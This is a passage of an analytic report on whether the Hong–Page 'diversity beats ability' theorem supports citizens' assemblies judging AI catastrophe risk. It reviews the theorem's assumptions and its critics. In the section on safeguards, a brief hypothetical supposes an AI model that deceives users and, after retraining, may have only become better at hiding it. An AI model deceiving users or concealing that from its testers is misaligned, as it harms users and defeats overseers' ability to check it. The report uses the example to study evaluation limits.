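# Do lay publics judging AI risk meet the conditions under which diversity beats ability?

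## The claim that diverse groups beat able ones, and why it is applied to AI

According to the diversity-beats-ability result, a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers under certain conditions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, proved a theorem to support this claim and ran computer simulations. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, observe that the claim has since spread from democratic theory to team management. They also reran the original models and concluded that the models provide no reliable evidence of when diverse groups do better.

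The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a case for democracy on Hong and Page's result, arguing that including more people brings in more ways of thinking. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay she wrote with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity, to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. If the result carries over, a mixed group of ordinary people might judge the danger from AI better than a panel of top specialists. Whether it carries over depends on whether such a group meets the result's conditions.

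### Why the best people get stuck in the same places

Hong and Page imagine an organisation with a hard problem and 1,000 job applicants, all of them competent, who score between 60% and 90% on a test. The organisation could hire the top scorer alone, the 20 people with the next highest scores, or 20 people at random. Earlier research already supported hiring a team over the top scorer, since more people search more widely, but it gave little guidance on which team to hire. Hong and Page give conditions under which the random 20 are the better hire.

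The argument depends on how people get stuck. In the model, a problem solver is a rule that takes a candidate answer and returns either the same answer or another one. The candidates might be designs for a petrol engine, valued by their fuel efficiency. Each person has a method for finding better designs, which Hong and Page call a heuristic. Eventually the person reaches a design that their heuristic can't improve, though a better one exists. That design is a sticking point, or local optimum. A group stops only at an answer where every member is stuck, because anyone who can see an improvement moves the whole group on.

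Suppose a problem has one best answer and six inferior ones, numbered 1 to 6, where people can get stuck. The top scorers can all get stuck at 1 and 2 but nowhere else. Three middling applicants can each get stuck at three answers: one at 1, 3 and 4, another at 2, 3 and 5, and the last at 1, 5 and 6. Each does worse alone than a top scorer. But no answer traps all three, so whenever one gets stuck, another can carry on, and together they always reach the best answer. Twenty top scorers working together can still get stuck at 1 or 2, as any one of them could alone.

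This assumes that the top scorers get stuck in the same places, which is likely if the organisation draws its team from a large pool. People score well on a test when their approach suits it. Among 1,000 applicants, many will take roughly that approach, so the top 20 will tend to think alike.

Cognitive diversity is difference in how people mentally arrange their options or in the heuristics they use to choose among them. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) gives the example of a cook with a bland squash soup who reaches for the cumin, notices the curry in the next jar and uses that instead. If the rack had been arranged by colour, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon. The order of the jars stands for the mental arrangement of options, and trying the neighbouring jar is the heuristic.

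Hong and Page distinguish cognitive diversity from differences in race, gender or age. They think background plausibly shapes how people approach problems, but they warn that groups with mixed backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust. The distinction matters for citizens' assemblies because organisers can balance a panel by age and region far more easily than by how people approach problems.

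### Page's four conditions

Page adapted the 2007 article from his book *The Difference*, and in it he puts the conditions in everyday terms:

1. The problem is hard, in the sense that no individual always finds the best answer. A standard engineering question needs one engineer, while an aircraft engine needs a team. Page adds in a footnote that if the best solver succeeds 99.9% of the time, the random team will not win, so the problem has to give even the best people real trouble.
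2. The solvers are capable. They have tools that bear on the problem and get stuck in only a limited number of places. Nobody should expect cold fusion from anthropologists and economists let loose in a physics lab. (The theorem's own version, the capability condition, is stricter: no member ever makes an answer worse.)
3. The solvers differ. For any answer short of the best, some of them can find an improvement, however small.
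4. The team is a reasonable size and comes from a large pool. If there are only 15 candidates, the best ten can't help being varied, and they should beat a random ten.

When all four hold, Page writes, the random team will almost always beat the team of the best. He thinks ability matters up to a threshold, and that past it diversity matters more. In his example, a firm that designs bowling shirts might do well to hire an applicant with a skateboard and a lot of tattoos, but a firm that trades derivatives should not hire someone who gave up mathematics in fifth grade. Much of the disagreement about lay people and AI is over whether judging AI risk is more like designing bowling shirts or trading derivatives.

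In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2013) calls each of the four conditions fairly reasonable and says the second requires people to be "relatively smart (or at least not too dumb)". She also says that her argument is purely a priori and that more work is needed to show when the assumptions apply to real democracies. Romaniega (2023) is much more critical, arguing in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that both Page's list and Landemore's leave out assumptions the theorem needs.

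### Searching, voting and averaging

People who talk about the wisdom of crowds often conflate three things a group can do. It can search for an answer, with members building on each other's attempts, vote between answers that have already been proposed, or average its members' estimates of some quantity. Each of these can make a group wiser than its members, but for different reasons and under different conditions.

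In an invented example from Landemore, three members of the French parliament have to choose a city for a trial programme, and each city has a true value out of 10. The deputy from Calvados thinks only a big city will do and suggests Marseille (7). The deputy from Corrèze answers that Paris (8) is better. The deputy from Pas de Calais points out that Paris is expensive and proposes a medium-sized city, Grenoble (9). This makes the deputy from Calvados think of Caen (10), a city in Calvados that nobody had suggested. Each speaker starts from where the last one stopped, a pattern called relay search in this report. The example depends heavily on the deputies agreeing at once that each new city is better than the last. If the deputy from Corrèze had gone on believing that Paris was better than Grenoble, the search might have stopped there.

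Voting doesn't require people to improve on one another's answers in turn. The classic result is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the right one. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

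Averaging works by cancelling errors. When people guess the size of Milwaukee, those who live in Chicago tend to guess too high and those from smaller cities too low (Landemore takes the example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein), so the average of a mixed group can land closer than the guesses from either place. Page gives the exact relation, which he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem. With errors squared,

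crowd's error = average individual error − spread of the guesses

where the spread is the variance of the guesses around their own average. Page checks it on seven analysts who forecast the top dozen picks in the 2005 draft of the NFL, the American football league. The analysts' errors ran from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The spread was 102.9. That leaves 34.4 as the error of the averaged forecast, better than the best analyst managed.

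The equation guarantees only that the crowd does no worse than its average member. The crowd beats its best member in this example, but it won't always. Diversity isn't valuable for its own sake, since a wild guess raises the average individual error as well as the diversity. Page adds that the members need reasonable models of what they are predicting. He thinks a car company's engineers would forecast well which of two designs will last longer, but would probably forecast badly what customers will want to buy.

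Hong and Page's result is about searching for solutions. Someone defending lay judgment can still appeal to voting, if they show that voters are better than chance and judge for themselves, or to averaging, if they show that people's errors point in different directions.

### What there is to judge about AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is very large and lasting harm caused by AI systems, up to human extinction. To judge the risk, a person needs a view on how likely it is, how it would happen, and which safeguards would work.

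Judging likelihood means making a prediction. The natural way to pool people's predictions is to average them, and Hong and Page's search model doesn't apply. Landemore's 2013 paper covers only problem solving, and she acknowledges that deliberation also involves prediction but leaves that to other work.

A route is a causal account of how things could go wrong. Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* discusses one well-known example, "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. "AI 2027" describes, month by month, a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with a real chance that humans catastrophically lose control. Landemore's essay also mentions a different fear, that governments will lose their sovereignty to whichever power controls the technology. A mixed group has a clear advantage in finding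 routes, since one member may think of one that the others have missed. But judging whether a route is technically possible takes a different skill, and a group that lacks it may move from a sound worry to an unsound one as it deliberates. The capability condition rules that out by assumption.

Safeguards come closest to the engine designs of the original model. One candidate is the pledge that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the sort of access to their systems that employees have. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge by risk thresholds that the companies define, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a witness whom all sides find credible. Like a move in a relay search, their reply takes the current answer, finds where it falls short and changes it. The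 diversity-beats-ability result would lead one to hope for such contributions from people like a political theorist and a former digital minister, though neither of them was picked by lot.

The comparison with engines is also weak because an engineer can measure an engine's efficiency on a test bench, but nobody can do the same for a safeguard against an event that has never happened. Landemore herself notes that when the values of the possible solutions are unknown, choosing between them is much like prediction. If so, part of the safeguards question resembles the likelihood question, and the diversity-beats-ability result helps less with that part than it is supposed to.

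Under proposals like Landemore's, the judging would be done by a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot and usually balanced on demographic traits, that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says mini-publics have tens or hundreds of members. Tang recalls that for one on AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024, Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, chose 447 people and seated them at tables of ten, where anyone with an idea had to convince the other nine before it went further.

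Landemore made an early version of this argument about AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang 2023). Some of her reasons, such as that people are owed a say in decisions that will change their lives, don't depend on getting the right answer. But the August 2026 essay also recommends slower and more inclusive stages of consultation because they would add "a wider range of minds to catch what a narrower one would miss". This is a claim about accuracy, so it needs Hong and Page's conditions or some substitute for them.

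Other tasks for an assembly depend much less on the conditions. An August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests that citizens could settle in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and could judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both questions concern which norms a society accepts, and its members are a good source on that even if they can't tell a sound safeguard from a useless one.

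The rest of this report begins with the theorem and its exact assumptions. It then considers whether people would rank answers about AI risk in the same order, as the deputies ranked their cities, followed by the computer simulations and Landemore's step from a small searching group to a voting public. The evidence on the public covers what surveys and tests show lay people can judge about AI, whether a demographic mix makes a group think differently, and how far the same news, films and chatbots push everyone towards the same thoughts. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments provide the comparison with experts. The last group of studies covers real deliberations, including how briefing affects a panel's diversity and what happens when experts and lay people sit together. The conclusion covers how much of the case for including lay people remains where a condition fails.

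## What the mathematical theorem assumes and proves

The theorem starts from a finite set of candidate answers, X. A function V gives each answer a value between 0 and 1. Each problem solver is a function φ, with φ(x) the answer at which that person stops after starting from x. To measure someone's ability, Hong and Page imagine starting the person at a random answer and take the average value of the answers they stop at. Everyone uses the same V, which is the assumption of shared scoring that the next section examines. Romaniega reconstructs the other assumptions, some of which Hong and Page left implicit:

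1. There is one best answer, x*, with V(x*) = 1.
2. No two answers tie: if V(x) = V(y), then x = y.
3. No solver ever makes an answer worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every φ and every x. This is the capability condition.
4. A solver who has stopped stays stopped: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
5. Every solver sometimes fails: for each φ there is some x with φ(x) ≠ x*.
6. From every answer except the best, some solver can move: for each x ≠ x* there is some φ with φ(x) ≠ x.
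7. One solver, φ*, has a higher average than any other.
8. The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver.
9. Members work by relay search until they arrive at an answer where all of them are stuck.

The capability condition requires that no member ever move from any answer to a worse one. With 20 members and 50 answers, that makes 1,000 cases, and one failure violates the condition. On a panel about AI catastrophe, it would mean that no member ever swaps a working safeguard for a weaker one. Page's informal version, that all the solvers are smart, is much weaker, since formally it requires only that one could list the answers where each solver gets stuck. Romaniega points out that someone who turns every answer into the worst one gets stuck at exactly one answer, and so counts as smart.

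The assumptions also rule out yes-or-no questions, as *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows. If there are only two answers, anyone who can move from the worse answer reaches the best one and so never fails, which violates assumption 5. If nobody can move from the worse answer, that violates assumption 6. So the theorem can't support putting "should governments halt frontier training, yes or no?" to a citizens' assembly. It could at most apply to a search among several possible policies.

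### Four answers and three solvers

Romaniega illustrates the assumptions with four answers, a, b, c and d, and three solvers, here called Ruth, Sam and Tess. The table shows the answer each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

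Ruth is the best solver. If all four starts are equally likely, she finishes at b, b, d and d, which averages 0.75. Sam and Tess each average 0.6875, but together they do better than Ruth. Tess moves from a to b and Sam moves from b to c, where both are stuck. They finish at c from three of the four starts and at d from the other, an average of 0.8125. Romaniega's claim that a group without Ruth cannot outperform her here is a slip, since the pair loses to her only when the start is c. All three together always reach d, because Ruth or Tess moves from a to b, Sam moves from b to c, and Ruth moves from c to d.

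Now a fourth member, Vic, joins the group, leaving a, b and d alone but moving c back to a. That move is the only bad entry among the sixteen in the enlarged table. If the four speak in the order Ruth, Sam, Tess, Vic and start at a, Ruth moves to b, Sam moves to c, Tess stays there, and Vic moves back to a. The round then repeats forever, so the group, which always found the best answer without Vic, never settles on an answer.

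How much harm Vic does depends on the procedure. If Ruth spoke straight after Sam, she would take c to d before Vic could touch it. If the group picks each speaker at random, it reaches d eventually, because nobody moves away from d. Starting from a, that takes 16 turns on average, against 7.5 for the original three. (A fourth member who never changed anything would raise it to 10.)

Landemore has argued, in a debate that Romaniega quotes, that one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome" and at most delays it. In this example she is right if speakers are picked at random and the group has unlimited time. But a real panel has a deadline, and if time runs out just after Vic has spoken, the panel may recommend answer a, the worst available.

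### The proof, and what a large pool does

If a group includes every kind of solver and is at any answer other than the best, then by assumption 6 someone can move to a new one. The new answer is better, because the capability condition rules out a worse one and there are no ties. There are finitely many answers, so the group keeps improving until it reaches x*.

The comparison group is made up entirely of copies of the best solver, who fails from at least one starting point. A copy who takes over begins where the original stopped and, by assumption 4, stays there. A million copies therefore do no better than one. Their average is below 1, so the group with every kind of solver beats them.

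The last step is to get these two groups from random draws. Hong and Page claim that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and a larger N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the best N₁ from a separate random draw of N. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the draws with a die whose faces stand for six solvers, with face 1 the best. Fifty throws form the random group. It will almost certainly include all six solvers (the chance of missing any is under 0.1%), and a group with all six always finds the best answer. The other group is the best 50 results from 10,000 throws. Face 1 comes up about 1,667 times, so those 50 are all copies of solver 1.

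Page's "large pool" condition therefore covers two requirements. The random group has to be large enough to include every kind of solver, and the draw from which the top group is chosen has to be large enough for copies of the best solver to fill every place. Romaniega calls the result paradoxical, since an organisation that wants a strong top group would do better to choose from fewer candidates. If the draw produced one of each solver, the top six would include all of them and would never fail.

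The theorem therefore assumes that the members of the top group are identical. Hong and Page acknowledge that this is "an artifact of the finite version" and say that in a more general version the best performers are similar but not identical. Romaniega replies that the general version gets this similarity by assuming that solvers who perform nearly as well as the best one also think much like it. Surveys of experts are the evidence for whether the leading experts on AI risk think alike.

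Even in the four-answer example, whether the top pair beats a random pair depends on how many copies of each person the pool contains. If it has unlimited copies of Ruth, Sam and Tess, the top pair from a large draw is two Ruths, who average 0.75, and a random pair does better, averaging about 0.81. If there is only one of each, the top pair is Ruth plus either Sam or Tess, who are tied for second place. If a coin toss settles the tie, the top pair averages 0.875 and beats a random pair, which averages about 0.85.

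Assumption 7, that there is a single best solver, protects the result in a similar way. Hong and Page say it holds whenever no two answers have the same value and all starts are equally likely. Romaniega gives a counterexample. Let the answers be worth 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver can improve only the third answer, moving from it to the best. Another moves from either of the two lowest answers to the third and gets stuck there. Both average 0.625 across the four starts, so they share first place, and together they always find the best answer. No random group can beat a top group that contains them both. Exact ties like this may be rare, but any real test of ability has some error, and an organisation often can't tell which of several strong candidates is best.

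The size of the random group, N₁, matters too. Hong and Page let N₁ grow until the group includes every useful solver, but a real panel has a fixed number of seats. If one person in a hundred has the approach that gets a group unstuck, a random panel of 20 has about an 18% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 150 has about a 78% chance. If one person in a thousand has it, the panel of 150 has only a 14% chance.

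### Thompson's critique and the replies

Thompson argues that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it and trivial once repaired. It fails when there are ties, because Hong and Page left out assumption 2. They took assumption 6 to mean that when one person gets stuck, another can find an improvement, but it guarantees only that another person can move.

In her counterexample, a is worth 1, b and c are both worth 2, and d is worth 3. The best solver takes a to d but is stuck at b and at c. Another solver moves a and b to c, and a third moves a and c to b. For every answer except d, at least one solver can move to another answer, as assumption 6 requires. But once the group is at b or c, the two weaker solvers only move it back and forth between them and it never reaches d, so the three together do no better than the best one alone.

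Page replied to Thompson in a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published her article. He said that her counterexample breaks a condition in his book *The Difference*, under which some of the solvers can find an answer of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book instead requires that any answer short of the best "is not a local optimum" for some of the solvers. Page has a better case than Romaniega allows, because in the 2004 paper's general model a local optimum is an answer from which a person finds nothing of higher value. With that definition, the book's condition does rule out Thompson's example. But the published theorem uses the weaker condition φ(x) ≠ x, so her objection to it stands.

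The error is real but easy to fix. Banning ties fixes it, and so does requiring outright that from every answer short of the best, someone can find a better one. Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) treats the error as minor and proposes a tie-breaking rule instead, arguing that shoppers who can't choose between one more apple and one more orange still get to the checkout. Romaniega shows that this rule doesn't fix the theorem, because it picks b or c and nobody at either answer knows the way to d.

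Thompson's objection to the practical use of the theorem is harder to answer. Page recommends that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants look for difference and not simply rank them by score. Thompson replies that the theorem has no bearing on hiring unless the employer can clone the applicants and wants a staff of tens of thousands. The clones would also have to behave like copies of a computer program, which would all paint the same wall if told to paint a house, whereas people would divide up the walls.

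Romaniega makes the same point with the mathematician Terence Tao. Under the theorem's assumptions, 100 copies of Tao working on a very hard problem would get no further than one. It is at least as reasonable to assume that a capable person gets further with more time, or that several capable people divide up the work. On either assumption, the top group keeps improving as it grows, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the random group wins.

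### Romaniega's charge, and a theorem for the other side

Romaniega goes further than Thompson and argues that the theorem only restates its premises. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes fails, and they assume enough about the other solvers that the whole set never fails. It follows immediately that the whole set beats the best solver. The harder part of their proof shows that random draws will eventually produce the two groups, and Romaniega says this part would be just as true of coloured stones in a box. The result also doesn't settle Hong and Page's own choice between 20 random applicants and the 20 high scorers, because the proof compares a group that contains every useful solver with copies of the single best one.

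The premises also imply more than Hong and Page's conclusion that the random group wins. They imply that a large enough random group always finds the best answer and that every member accepts it. Landemore defends the premises as plausible, but she also writes that deliberation "rarely produces unanimity". Romaniega sees a contradiction, because if real deliberations end in disagreement, at least one of the premises does not hold for them.

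To show how much depends on the choice of assumptions, Romaniega proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity". Its groups contain no copies of the same member, and at each step the speaker is chosen at random, with everyone having some chance of being chosen. Members can now disagree, and the discussion ends if one changes the answer and the next changes it straight back. In the ability group nobody ever makes an answer worse, but the members are much alike. On some problems they all know the best answer, and at every other answer exactly one of them can improve on it. In the diverse group, members can move on from almost every answer in many different ways, but one member makes one answer worse.

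The ability group always reaches the best answer, because at each step the one person with an improvement has some chance of speaking and eventually does. The diverse group sometimes fails, because the member with the bad move and a colleague can undo each other's work and end the discussion. Likewise, if Vic moved c back to b in the four-answer example, that would undo Sam's move from b to c and leave the group with b.

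This theorem has its conclusion built into its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's does. Romaniega allows bad moves only in the diverse group and adds a stopping rule that makes them hurt the group's result. The diverse group's disadvantage could still be tiny if there are hundreds of answers and one rare bad move. Members of the ability group must also differ from one another, since someone has to be able to improve each answer that the others are stuck on. Romaniega claims only that a small change to the capability condition can reverse the result, not that the theorem describes society. Calling the members of a citizens' assembly on AI "not too dumb", as Landemore does, therefore doesn't show that their diversity would beat ability, because Romaniega's losing group fits that description too.

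### Whether it matters that the theorem is trivial

If the premises were true of some real group, that group would find the best answer and do better than a specialist who sometimes fails, however short the proof is. Romaniega compares the theorem to inferring "p and q" from "p and q", which is a little unfair, because the premises describe what individual people do at individual answers, and the conclusion describes what they achieve together. Someone who had only the table for Ruth, Sam and Tess could easily infer that the three will always succeed together.

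The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson credits Hong and Page with a modest result. A coach picking a relay team will naturally take the fastest runners, and many people generalise from cases like this to the rule that the best team consists of the best individuals. Hong and Page show that this rule isn't true by definition, since it fails in a coherent model of group work. A simple example is enough to show that, but it doesn't show that the rule fails for any particular group. The argument for a citizens' assembly depends on the rule failing for panels that judge AI.

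That requires checking the premises, which is close to impossible to do directly. Filling in a table like the one above means knowing the value of every answer, including the best one, and anybody who knew that would not need a panel. Nobody knows these values for safeguards against AI catastrophe, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether people become more accurate when they change their views, or whether lay people raise sound points that specialists have missed.

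The premises are also false if taken literally, because no pool of people contains unlimited copies of anyone. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases, but thinks critics have dismissed it too quickly. He keeps a mechanism he calls baton-passing, in which one person carries on from where another got stuck. He argues that it works in more settings than the theorem covers, including bargaining between people who don't share values, but concedes that "diversity doesn't really trump ability". *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai's systematic review of the diversity-beats-ability literature, concludes that the results generally support deliberative democrats, but also support bringing experts back in for certain kinds of decision.

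Baton-passing requires someone who can improve the answer where the others are stuck, and the others must accept the improvement. It doesn't require copies, a single best solver or a guarantee of success. It can still work after a few bad moves, as it does for the group with Vic when speakers come up at random and there is time to recover. For lay people to add something to a panel of AI specialists in this way, they would have to improve the answer at some of the points where specialists get stuck, often enough to make up for the times they lead the panel away from a good answer.

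## Whether people would score answers about AI risk alike

For one person to improve on another's answer, the rest of the group has to see that the new answer is better. The theorem assumes this, because all its solvers use the same value function V. Page's four everyday conditions omit the assumption. Landemore includes part of it in a passage that Romaniega quotes, requiring everyone to recognise the best solution once somebody points it out. Romaniega mostly sets the assumption aside, since a defender can always call it an idealisation, like ignoring friction in physics. That idealisation is reasonable when people score answers nearly alike, but they may score answers about AI catastrophe very differently.

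Shared scoring requires shared aims and recognition. Members share aims when they want the same things from an answer and weigh them the same way. Recognition is the ability to tell which of two answers serves those aims better. Two engineers might disagree about a bridge because one cares more about its cost, or because one has miscalculated the load.

### How one disagreement can stop a search

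Suppose Ana, Ben, Cho and Dev have to recommend how to check a new AI model before its release. There are three possible arrangements, listed here from worst to best:

- **Self-testing:** the company tests the model and publishes the results.
- **Hired evaluators:** the company pays outside experts to test the model but sets the pass mark itself.
- **Public standard:** outside experts test the model and a regulator sets the pass mark.

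All four people would rank the public standard first if somebody mentioned it. Ana and Ben also rank the other two correctly. Cho and Dev rank them the other way round because they think approval from a paid evaluator would give the public false comfort. Nobody thinks of the public standard at the start. Ben will think of it only once the group is discussing hired evaluators and he wonders who sets the pass mark.

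The group starts with self-testing, and Ana suggests hired evaluators. If a change needs everyone's consent, Cho and Dev block it. If it needs a majority, the vote is tied two to two and the change fails. Either way, the group keeps self-testing, the worst arrangement, and Ben never has his idea. If instead each person can change the group's answer on their turn, the result depends on the speaking order. If the order is Ana, Ben, Cho, Dev, the group reaches the public standard in two turns. If the order is Ana, Cho, Ben, Dev, then Cho reverses Ana's change before Ben can speak, and the same thing happens in every round.

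This example meets Landemore's requirement, since the best answer is obvious to all four as soon as they think of it. The group fails because its members disagree about the lesser answers along the way. Romaniega relates this to the political philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Gaus. On his reading, Rawls allows that reasonable people may score the options differently and still rank the same one first, while Gaus doubts that they would agree even on that. Cho and Dev disagree with the others only in the way Rawls allows, but that is enough to stop the search. So the theorem can fail to apply even if everyone would accept the best answer.

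Cho moves only to answers that Cho thinks are better. But by the true values, going back to self-testing makes the answer worse, which breaks the capability condition. So people acting in good faith can break that condition just by having different aims.

Stopping early is particularly bad for a group of lay people. If a group gets stuck after a step or two, its result depends mostly on the quality of its first suggestions, and specialists usually start with better ones. Specialists may also agree more, which keeps their search going longer. But if they agree because they all work for AI companies, their shared aims may differ from the public's.

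### Three questions about AI

When a programmer fixes a bug, anyone can rerun the program and see within seconds whether it still crashes. A bridge takes longer to judge, but engineers can calculate the loads, test it with lorries before it opens and study past collapses. People who disagreed about the design can usually agree about how it performed.

Some problems give no such feedback, but people can still recognise the answer through argument. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Most people get this wrong alone but accept the answer when someone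 explains it. Mercier and Landemore argue in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* that individual reasoning works best when people use it to make and judge arguments in public deliberation. If they are right, a panel might recognise a better answer about AI without being able to test it.

When a panel has to decide which route to catastrophe is most likely, members' aims hardly matter once they agree on what counts as a catastrophe, because everyone wants the most accurate answer. Argument can expose a route that contradicts itself or includes an impossible step, but it is unlikely to settle whether a route has a 1% or a 10% chance. Waiting won't settle it either, since both figures remain believable if the catastrophe never comes. People may also be drawn to more detailed stories. Each added detail makes a month-by-month scenario like "AI 2027" more vivid but can't make it more likely, because a story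 with an extra step is never more probable than the same story without it.

On **whether a given safeguard works**, members mostly want the same thing, and there is some feedback because testers can attack the safeguard and see whether it holds. A failure is informative, but a success shows only that the safeguard survived the attacks the testers thought of. Suppose a company catches its model deceiving users, retrains it and then catches no more deception. The model may have stopped deceiving or become better at it, and a panel reading the transcripts could not tell which. Ben's question about who sets the pass mark is much more like the card puzzle, because anyone can see the gap once he has pointed it out. Lay people are therefore more likely to recognise improvements in who does the checking, who pays for it and what happens after a failure than in the technical parts of a safeguard.

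The hardest of the three questions is **whether to delay a training run**. One member may be waiting for a medical treatment that AI could speed up, another may fear for her grandchildren, and a third may worry about a rival country getting ahead. They could agree on every fact and still rank a year's delay differently. Recognizing the best answer is no easier, because people would have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, whether the safeguards work, and what other developers would do in the meantime. If the run were delayed, nobody could later observe what would have happened had it gone ahead on time.

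Romaniega raises the same problem about juries. He asks how anyone could determine whether charging an innocent person with one combination of crimes is better or worse than charging them with another. Researchers can find out how each person ranks the options, but the theorem needs a single ranking that everyone shares. Critics call this the oracle assumption because it treats the group as if it could ask an oracle which of two answers is better. Benson argues in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* that Landemore, by relying on this assumption, underestimates how complex political problems are. His objection is strongest for the delay and weakest for points like Ben's.

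### Why yes-or-no questions don't fit

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, by the economist John Weymark, notes that deliberative assemblies often consider only two options. The theorem can't apply to them, even if everybody scores the options alike, because it assumes that every solver sometimes fails, and with two options anyone who can leave the wrong one reaches the right one and never fails. One person can't improve on the answer where another got stuck, because there is no answer between the two. An assembly voting on whether to pause frontier training may still judge well, but the argument for that would have to rest on something else, such as the mathematics of voting. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, contrasts such questions with Hong and Page's simulations, where teams search thousands of options, and studies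 diversity and expertise in a separate model for two options.

Adding one more option removes the contradiction. Suppose the answers, from worst to best, are to carry on, to pause for six months, and to pause until the developer meets certain safety conditions. One member would move from carrying on to the conditional pause, but would settle for six months if the group started there. Another would move from six months to the conditional pause, but sees nothing wrong with carrying on. Each member alone would get stuck at one of the two worse answers, but together they reach the best answer from any starting point.

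The organisers of an assembly could ask how to slow AI training instead of whether to slow it. Pauses can differ in length, in which models they cover and in what ends them, and four choices for each would give 64 versions. But the members would then have to rank all 64 in the same order, which is much harder than agreeing on the order of two.

### Whether discussion brings the scores together

Defenders of deliberation can reply that people's scores aren't fixed and that discussion brings them closer together. This is plausible for mistakes like those in the card puzzle, and Cho and Dev might drop their objection after hearing Ana's reasons.

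The evidence that discussion reliably leads people to score answers alike is weak. James Fishkin, a political scientist, devised the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. In Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* (2009), he reports "no consistent pattern of decreased variance in opinion". His polls use confidential questionnaires so that nobody feels pressed to agree. A panel told to write joint recommendations might converge more, though some of that agreement would come from the pressure he tries to avoid. Fishkin doesn't regard lasting disagreement as a failure, because people at least come to understand the reasons on each side. But a relay search needs its members to agree on which answer is better, and they may still disagree after they understand each other's reasons.

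People can also converge on the wrong view. If Ana and Ben adopted Cho and Dev's view, all four would rank the arrangements alike and choose self-testing.

A panel might instead work around its differences in aims by bargaining, and Barrett extends baton-passing to this setting. All four members prefer the public standard to self-testing, so it would have passed if someone had proposed it at the start, despite their disagreement about hired evaluators. In the argument over delaying a training run, the patient and the grandmother might both accept a plan that delays the largest general-purpose model and lets medical research continue. But the search ends when no proposal suits everyone, which may happen far short of the best answer. A panel with a wide range of values will probably hear more proposals than a uniform one, but fewer of them will suit everyone.

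The panel could also settle a disagreement by a provisional vote and continue from the winning position. With a fifth member voting, Ben would have had the chance to have his idea only if that member sided with Ana rather than Cho. To be sure of missing nothing, the panel would have to explore both sides of every such disagreement, and ten disagreements would produce 1,024 combinations.

### How large an error the result can survive

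People can also misjudge the facts slightly without changing the result. If every member's estimate of every answer is off by less than half the smallest gap between any two true values, nobody ranks two answers in the wrong order, and the search goes exactly as it would if everyone knew the true values. With three answers worth 20, 50 and 90 out of 100, the smallest gap is 30, so errors below 15 points do no harm. With 64 versions of a pause on the same scale, the smallest gap is at most about 1.6 points, so the result is guaranteed only if every error is below about 0.8 points.

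That is stricter than a panel needs, because a panel loses very little by confusing two nearly equal answers. But small losses can add up. Suppose five answers are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. One member slightly prefers the 9 to the 10 and the 7 to the 8, and another slightly prefers the 8 to the 9 and the 6 to the 7. If each looks only at the next answer down, they can take turns moving the group from 10 to 6, although neither misjudges any answer's value by more than 0.6. Either could see that 10 is better than 6 by comparing them directly. A panel can prevent this by keeping a list of the answers it has abandoned and comparing its final choice with all of them.

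Looking back doesn't help with a large mistake that most members share. If nearly everyone on a panel wrongly believes that a company can always switch off a dangerous system, they will overrate a plan that relies on the off switch every time they compare it with another. Discussion can correct them if someone in the room knows better and can show why. If the evidence is a technical result that the others can't judge, they have to decide whether to trust the person who brings it.

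## What computer simulations of group search show

Hong and Page's computer simulation compares ten different top scorers with ten solvers picked at random. This is closer to the choice between a panel of specialists and a citizens' assembly than their theorem, which needs unlimited copies of every solver.

### Ten of the best against ten at random

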